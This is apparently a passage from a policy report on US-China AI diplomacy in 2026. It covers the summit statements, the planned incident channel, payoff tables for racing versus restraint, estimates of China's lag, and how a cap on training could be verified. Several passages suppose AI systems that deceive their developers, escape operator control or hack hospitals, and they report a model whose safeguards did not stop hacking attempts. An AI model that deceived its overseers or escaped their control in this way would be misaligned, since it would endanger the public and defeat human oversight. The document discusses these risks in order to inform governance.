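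Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development that month, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development. Earlier in the month, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". At the summit, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

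The summit's results on AI are the best documented of the year because both governments published them. The American text is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 25 September, and the Chinese text is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts match almost word for word, so officials presumably negotiated the wording.

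| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The American name could easily mislead readers into thinking that the two countries had opened talks on the far more capable systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration calls all AI "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had also agreed to the new term. The Chinese text, published a day later, still uses "AI".

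The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Xinhua's list doesn't connect it to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

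### The incident channel

The new channel is less clearly defined than the nuclear hotline to which a ChinaTechNews headline compares it. The September texts on AI don't define an incident, name anyone to answer the call or set a deadline for making it. When Washington and Moscow created their hotline in June 1963, they signed a memorandum that specified the equipment, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio backup through Tangier. In 1971 they signed a second agreement, which obliged each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war.

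Chinese officials apparently meant to fill these gaps in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems at the next round. Wallstreetcn republished the account as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

The first topic was how to classify and grade AI risks. The two governments would need a shared idea of what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The Chinese side also wanted to place AI within broader exchanges and give more countries a voice. All this comes from one unnamed source and describes what one side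 hoped to discuss.

A duty to report would be the first real obligation between the two countries on AI. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company escaped its operators' control and started breaking into the computers of American hospitals, the US government might mistake this for a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University quoted in the newsletter, warned of this kind of misreading before the Beijing summit. A quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation if the Americans believed it.

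But to make that call, the Chinese government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a powerful system. It might prefer to say nothing and hope nobody traced the attack. The other side may also decline the call, as China did in February 2023, when the Pentagon asked for one between the two defence chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

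The channel was still unfinished in November. Sputnik's Chinese service reported on 11 November that Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations in a speech that the two countries were setting up a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear evidence that the new dialogue has met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn.

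Bessent's November speech is ambiguous. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported it as saying that a new dialogue had started, but he may have meant the September meeting or preparations for the next one. On 24 November, a photo caption beside Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin still described the next round as set for that month.

Officials could have met quietly or in the last few days of the month. But no meeting has been confirmed, so there is no list of participants and no way to tell whether they discussed the agenda Yuyuan Tantian described. If they didn't meet, both governments missed a date they had published two months earlier. That would be a small failure, but the second round of the Geneva talks fell through in much the same way.

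### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day.

Xinhua published the official Chinese readout as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). According to the readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout contains no military pledge.

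Bessent was more concrete the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He considered this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect it.

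His wording shifted during the interview. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone that picks out a single truck and fires at it. But he also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone strike on one truck is not a major operation, so the narrower wording would leave out most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to use. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's advice would count as involved.

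It is unclear whether Xi agreed to any of this. He may have accepted the point during the meeting, and his officials may have left it out of the readout because the People's Liberation Army hadn't approved it. Or Bessent may have described Xi's general remark about human control as a military promise. Readouts are selective, so the omission doesn't amount to a denial. But China published the nuclear statement in 2024, which shows that it is willing to announce such a commitment when it has made one. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, it is safer to treat it as an American claim.

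Trump made his strongest remarks on regulation that day to the other APEC leaders rather than in his meeting with Xi. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to the White House press pool, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said the United States opposed and wouldn't allow "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" the technology.

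Other reporters heard a different word. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "globalist" regulation, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fits that version better. "Robust" and "globalist" sound somewhat alike, so someone probably misheard. "Robust" regulation would include American laws, while "globalist" is aimed at rules from abroad. The difference matters little for an international cap on training, because Trump also rejected anything that would control AI.

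The policy in the speech could change, and Trump had said in May that he wanted some guardrails. Xi didn't propose a cap either. He told the same gathering that AI was an engine of growth and encouraged its members to use it more widely.

The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction still need their approval, so trade may take up most of the meeting.

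### How firm are these commitments?

A document can bind the states that agree to it even if it isn't called a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. A spoken assurance can also bind a state. In 1933 the court's predecessor held Norway to one that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland.

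The content of the American and Chinese statements on AI, rather than their informality, is therefore the reason they create no clear obligations. In September each government published its own text, and they mostly agreed to "exchange views". The promise to establish an incident channel comes closest to an obligation, but it has no deadline and no details that either side could breach.

| Item | Who stated it | Legally binding? | Specific? | Verifiable? | Limits AI development? |
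|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Both | No | No commitments made | Nothing to verify | No |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both | No | Partly: covers the decision, not the systems behind it | No | No, only one use of AI |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | China in May, both in September | No | Partly: a month but no official agenda | Yes, if the governments announce their meetings | No |
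| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | No | No: nobody has defined an incident | Partly: a test call shows that it works, not that a government reports everything | No |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | United States only | No | No: Bessent gave several versions | No | No, only one use of AI |

None of these commitments prohibits a laboratory in either country from starting a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or requires its government to tell the other about it. On the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the incident channel would be part of the second stage, along with advance notice of such runs. The two governments still haven't made the promise about AI-driven cyberattacks that belongs to the first stage.

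## Whether US-China talks could produce binding limits

Talks between the United States and China could produce a binding limit only if both governments came to prefer mutual restraint to a race. That depends largely on whether they think the winner of a race would be safe.

### Two views of the same choice

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI development or race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the view that winning the race is safe.

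| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by breaking the promise unless the other could punish or stop it.

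Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table exaggerates the case for racing. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because hurried developers take more risks. They also lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build very capable AI may be unable to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with their numbers, a government never does worse by racing. If the other side holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the other side races, it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing too, so a president who fears the other side will race would still race.

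The choice changes if winning is itself dangerous. Suppose a country that races alone might well lose control of what it builds, so its payoff falls to 2:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government now does best by copying the other, which makes this a coordination problem. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p:

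value of restraint = 3p

value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice for each side when p, the chance that the other side also shows restraint, is above 50%. Good inspections might raise p that far without heavy penalties, because neither side gains by cheating a partner that keeps its word.

One government that is not convinced that racing is dangerous is enough to prevent binding limits. If the United States thinks winning is safe, it races. China then does better to race as well, even if its leaders think the race is dangerous.

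### What could change leaders' minds

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed how the United States and the Soviet Union saw nuclear weapons. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war was at least one in three. Within ten months the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

For AI, the most persuasive evidence would be a system that deceived its developers or escaped their control in a way that scientists in both countries could reproduce. Beijing can easily dismiss a warning from an American company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society recalls that Chinese officials first treated the announcement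 as hype or as a pretext for denying China access, and only later began to worry. Results from Chinese researchers should be harder to dismiss. Shanghai AI Lab now tests models for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder has said that the lab's results resemble Anthropic's.

But Mythos also gives governments a reason to race, because a model that can break into a rival's networks is both frightening and something they would like to have first. Lee thinks Beijing fears such systems but also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. An accident that badly hurt the country that caused it would be stronger evidence than Mythos that winning the race is unsafe.

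Evidence that methods for controlling AI keep working on much more capable models could also make leaders less willing to agree to a limit. The first table would then be more accurate, and the case for a limit would be weaker.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

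In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, made a similar estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one public mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, which developers could not have practised on, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, but it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results.

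In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at front-end coding, the work of building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. But government testers found it far behind at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

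China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the US-China performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. This percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast test scores are rising. By late November, reports were less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said the gap could be as much as nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

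Chinese models still seem to be about seven or eight months behind American ones overall. But as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, what matters more for a limit is how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, for example by smuggling chips or distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would eventually run out of new material to copy. They might match today's best American model in seven months but need much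 longer to surpass it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much longer.

### Why both sides might refuse a freeze

If both countries stopped, the United States would give up an advantage and China would have to accept second place, and which of them would lose more depends on the kind of limit. A freeze on all frontier training would keep China about seven months behind for as long as it lasted. A shared cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run would let China catch up, since it has well over a million H100-equivalents and 200,000 could complete a run of that size in about four months at 50% utilisation. The United States could still use its larger stock of chips for more experiments and more copies of its models, but not for a bigger training run.

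In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused, but it accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, after it had caught up. China may likewise become more willing to accept a limit as it closes the gap with the United States in AI. If so, export controls that widen the gap make a freeze harder to negotiate.

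Treasury Secretary Bessent takes the opposite view. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". A lead gives Washington something to offer only if it is willing to give up some of it, and Bessent also said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance".

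### Treaties and executive agreements

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

A president can instead make an executive agreement, alone or with the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the 1972 missile freeze that way. Under international law, such an agreement is as binding as a treaty. A president acting alone could conclude one in days, but the next president could abandon it just as quickly. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Opponents of an AI limit would surely argue that the law covers frontier AI.

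Senate approval gives an agreement only limited protection, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A statute would last longer, since a president can't repeal it, and the government would probably need one anyway to restrain American companies.

Under existing law, US officials can act very quickly against a finished model, but they have no clear power to forbid a training run inside the United States. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models under export control law, and the company withdrew Fable from public use. The government has since lifted the restriction on Fable.

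### How China makes and carries out commitments

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. Ratification is rarely an obstacle, because the Communist Party's leaders have already decided to join by then. China ratified the agreement on its new AI cooperation organisation about four months after signing it.

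Ministries then turn the commitment into regulations. China issued rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, more than a year before it became a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies already have to assess and register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. These rules don't cover a model that a company trains and keeps to itself, so a cap on training would need new rules, which Beijing could probably write within months.

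The People's Liberation Army would be harder to bring under a cap. It answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, so civilian regulators couldn't open a military data centre to foreign inspectors on their own authority.

A promise by Xi is more likely to become law than a promise by an American president, because no opposition party in China can block it. But outsiders would be less likely to learn whether officials enforced it, because China lacks the independent courts and press that help expose violations in the United States.

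### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the talks to stay modest and not aim for a binding treaty. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. They base this on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each side promised something it wanted to do anyway. Export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

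Such an exchange could start quickly, and better tests would help both countries. But it wouldn't help solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races because it can't rely on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines might come later, once the two governments trust each other a little more. That answer would be stronger if AI developed more slowly. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use 25 times as much compute after two years of confidence-building.

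Other analysts want more from the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would seek some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's, but he also wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can. Beijing seems to have little reason to sign an agreement with that aim.

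Advocates of a full halt, such as Scher and colleagues, think the danger is too great for modest steps, because a channel for reporting incidents is little use if the incident is the permanent loss of human control. Their critics can point out that neither president has proposed any cap on training and that some of the necessary inspection technology isn't ready. The advocates can reasonably reply that positions can change quickly in a crisis and that a government without a draft treaty would lose months. This justifies preparing a treaty now, but it is little evidence that either government will sign one.

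### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer 2026), argues that Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Singer also thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and proposes starting with narrow talks on testing models for extreme risks. Wariness about the trade is reasonable because China could easily drop its safety promise after receiving chips that would be hard to take back.

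Yet Washington has already offered chips without asking for any limit on AI development in return. The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together, those 750,000 or so chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025. If Washington will allow chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, it could reasonably ask for inspections as well.

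Beijing may not concede much in exchange for these H200s. Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May, and Lee notes that Chinese officials had slowed earlier purchases because they feared dependence on American technology. According to the Fudan analysis, China is unlikely to accept conditional sales as a substitute for fair market access, and chips are the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. McGuire and the Brookings authors want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, but Chinese negotiators will probably keep raising them. The wider trade truce is fragile, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the new chip restrictions among the threats to it.

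Singer's objection would be much weaker if the chips went in batches to data centres that inspectors could enter. Each delivery could then depend on the result of the last inspection.

The United States could also offer China help with cyber defence as an incentive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos to help about 150 organisations in 15 countries strengthen their systems, but it included no Chinese institutions when it began. Triolo writes in DigiChina that Washington should at least consider including China for defensive uses, though elsewhere he has called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

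### What Chinese officials and scholars want

The Chinese views collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* are mostly cautious as well. Ambassador Xie Feng wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises and shared definitions of risk. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules, but neither he nor the other two asked for a cap on training.

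Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. The worry is reasonable, since Washington does restrict cloud services. But a limit that exempted open models and rented computing would allow two of the easiest ways to evade it. Giving each country the same right to inspect the other would meet her demand for reciprocity better than exempting whole technologies.

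The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security ministry, comes closer to the view that racing endangers everyone. In its essay, it warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and says only China and the United States can lead the world to a solution. That may be sincere, or it may mainly be an argument for treating China as an equal. Restraint that gave up some advantage would be more convincing, for example if Beijing stopped a leading company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

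### Would China keep its word?

American sceptics often cite the promise that Xi and Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 a senior American intelligence official said China was violating it. Chinese sceptics can cite the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left while inspectors were still reporting Iranian compliance.

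A case under the Montreal Protocol may be a better guide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned, were rising again. Air samples from South Korea and Japan let them trace about half the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the chemical to make foam. Chinese authorities cracked down after outsiders found evidence that Beijing couldn't easily dispute, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

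That success might not carry over to AI, because training leaves no such trace. Beijing also had little to gain from a few illegal foam factories, but it might order a secret training run itself, in which case exposure wouldn't lead to a crackdown. The sceptics are right that a limit can't rest on China's word, but it can't rest on America's either, so this is more an argument for inspections than against talks.

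### How the United States and the Soviet Union did it

The first nuclear limits covered only what each side could check from a distance. Test ban talks began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. The United States wanted seven on-site visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which instruments abroad could detect. It left underground tests legal.

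The 1972 US-Soviet missile freeze took two and a half years to negotiate. It limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines, but it didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't see. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on training compute alone would leave a similar gap, since it wouldn't cover better algorithms or the compute used to run models after training.

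The Soviet Union let inspectors into its missile sites only after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was signed in December 1987 after six years of interrupted talks. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was willing to drop the old Soviet objection that inspection was spying. Inspection was also reciprocal, with Soviet inspectors watching a missile plant in Utah while Americans watched one in Votkinsk. In 1988 each country used its own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. These measurements helped settle how they would verify a 1974 treaty on underground tests, which took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country before their governments agreed on any limit.

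Private ownership makes an AI limit harder to achieve. The Utah plant belonged to a private company, but its missiles had one customer, the US government. OpenAI and Alibaba have millions of customers, and their shareholders would lose money under a cap. American companies can also go to court. Under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors need a warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry. In 1987 the US government retreated from its own demand for the right to visit any suspicious site, partly because it didn't want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants.

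An inspector with access to a model's weights could take home a working copy, which isn't possible when inspecting a missile. Companies will therefore resist inspections unless the methods keep the weights secret. But companies might also support binding limits. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July. Two months later, its chief executive announced a slowdown. A company that wants to slow down has good reason to prefer a rule that also covers its Chinese competitors.

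### From the easiest agreement to the hardest

The table ranks possible agreements by how hard they would be to verify and enforce, starting with the easiest.

| Agreement | How the other side would check it | What enforcement would take | Limits AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Nothing to check | Nothing | No |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Public evidence and intelligence | Diplomatic pressure | No |
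| Safety tests before release | Repeat the tests on released models | Fines or bans on sales | Release only |
| No open release of models with dangerous abilities | Download and test published models | Action before publication | Release only |
| Advance notice of the largest training runs | Satellites, chip records, some site visits | Penalties for undeclared runs | No |
| Cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | Chip registers and inspectors at large data centres | Power to halt a run, and control of chip sales | Yes |
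| Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP with limits on research | Searches for small sites, monitoring of researchers | The same, plus pressure on many more countries | Yes |

The two rules on release are easier to verify than they may seem. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on American servers, without inspectors in China, because the weights were public. Chinese testers have less access, since the strongest American models are closed and Washington still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users. A fair rule would have to give Chinese testers some access to these models.

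A ban on openly releasing dangerous models could be the first binding limit, because both governments fear what terrorists and criminals might do with them. Kimi K3 would have been a likely test case. It completed a whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to hack, and its developer, Moonshot, planned to publish its weights within days. But China's AI companies depend on open models to win users abroad, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish theirs, so both governments would have to change policy to agree to a ban.

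A cap on training is a much larger step. Even the 10²⁷ limit would require inspectors in the most valuable data centres of both countries and probably a new American law. Neither government has much reason to accept such a limit while it thinks it could win the AI race safely.
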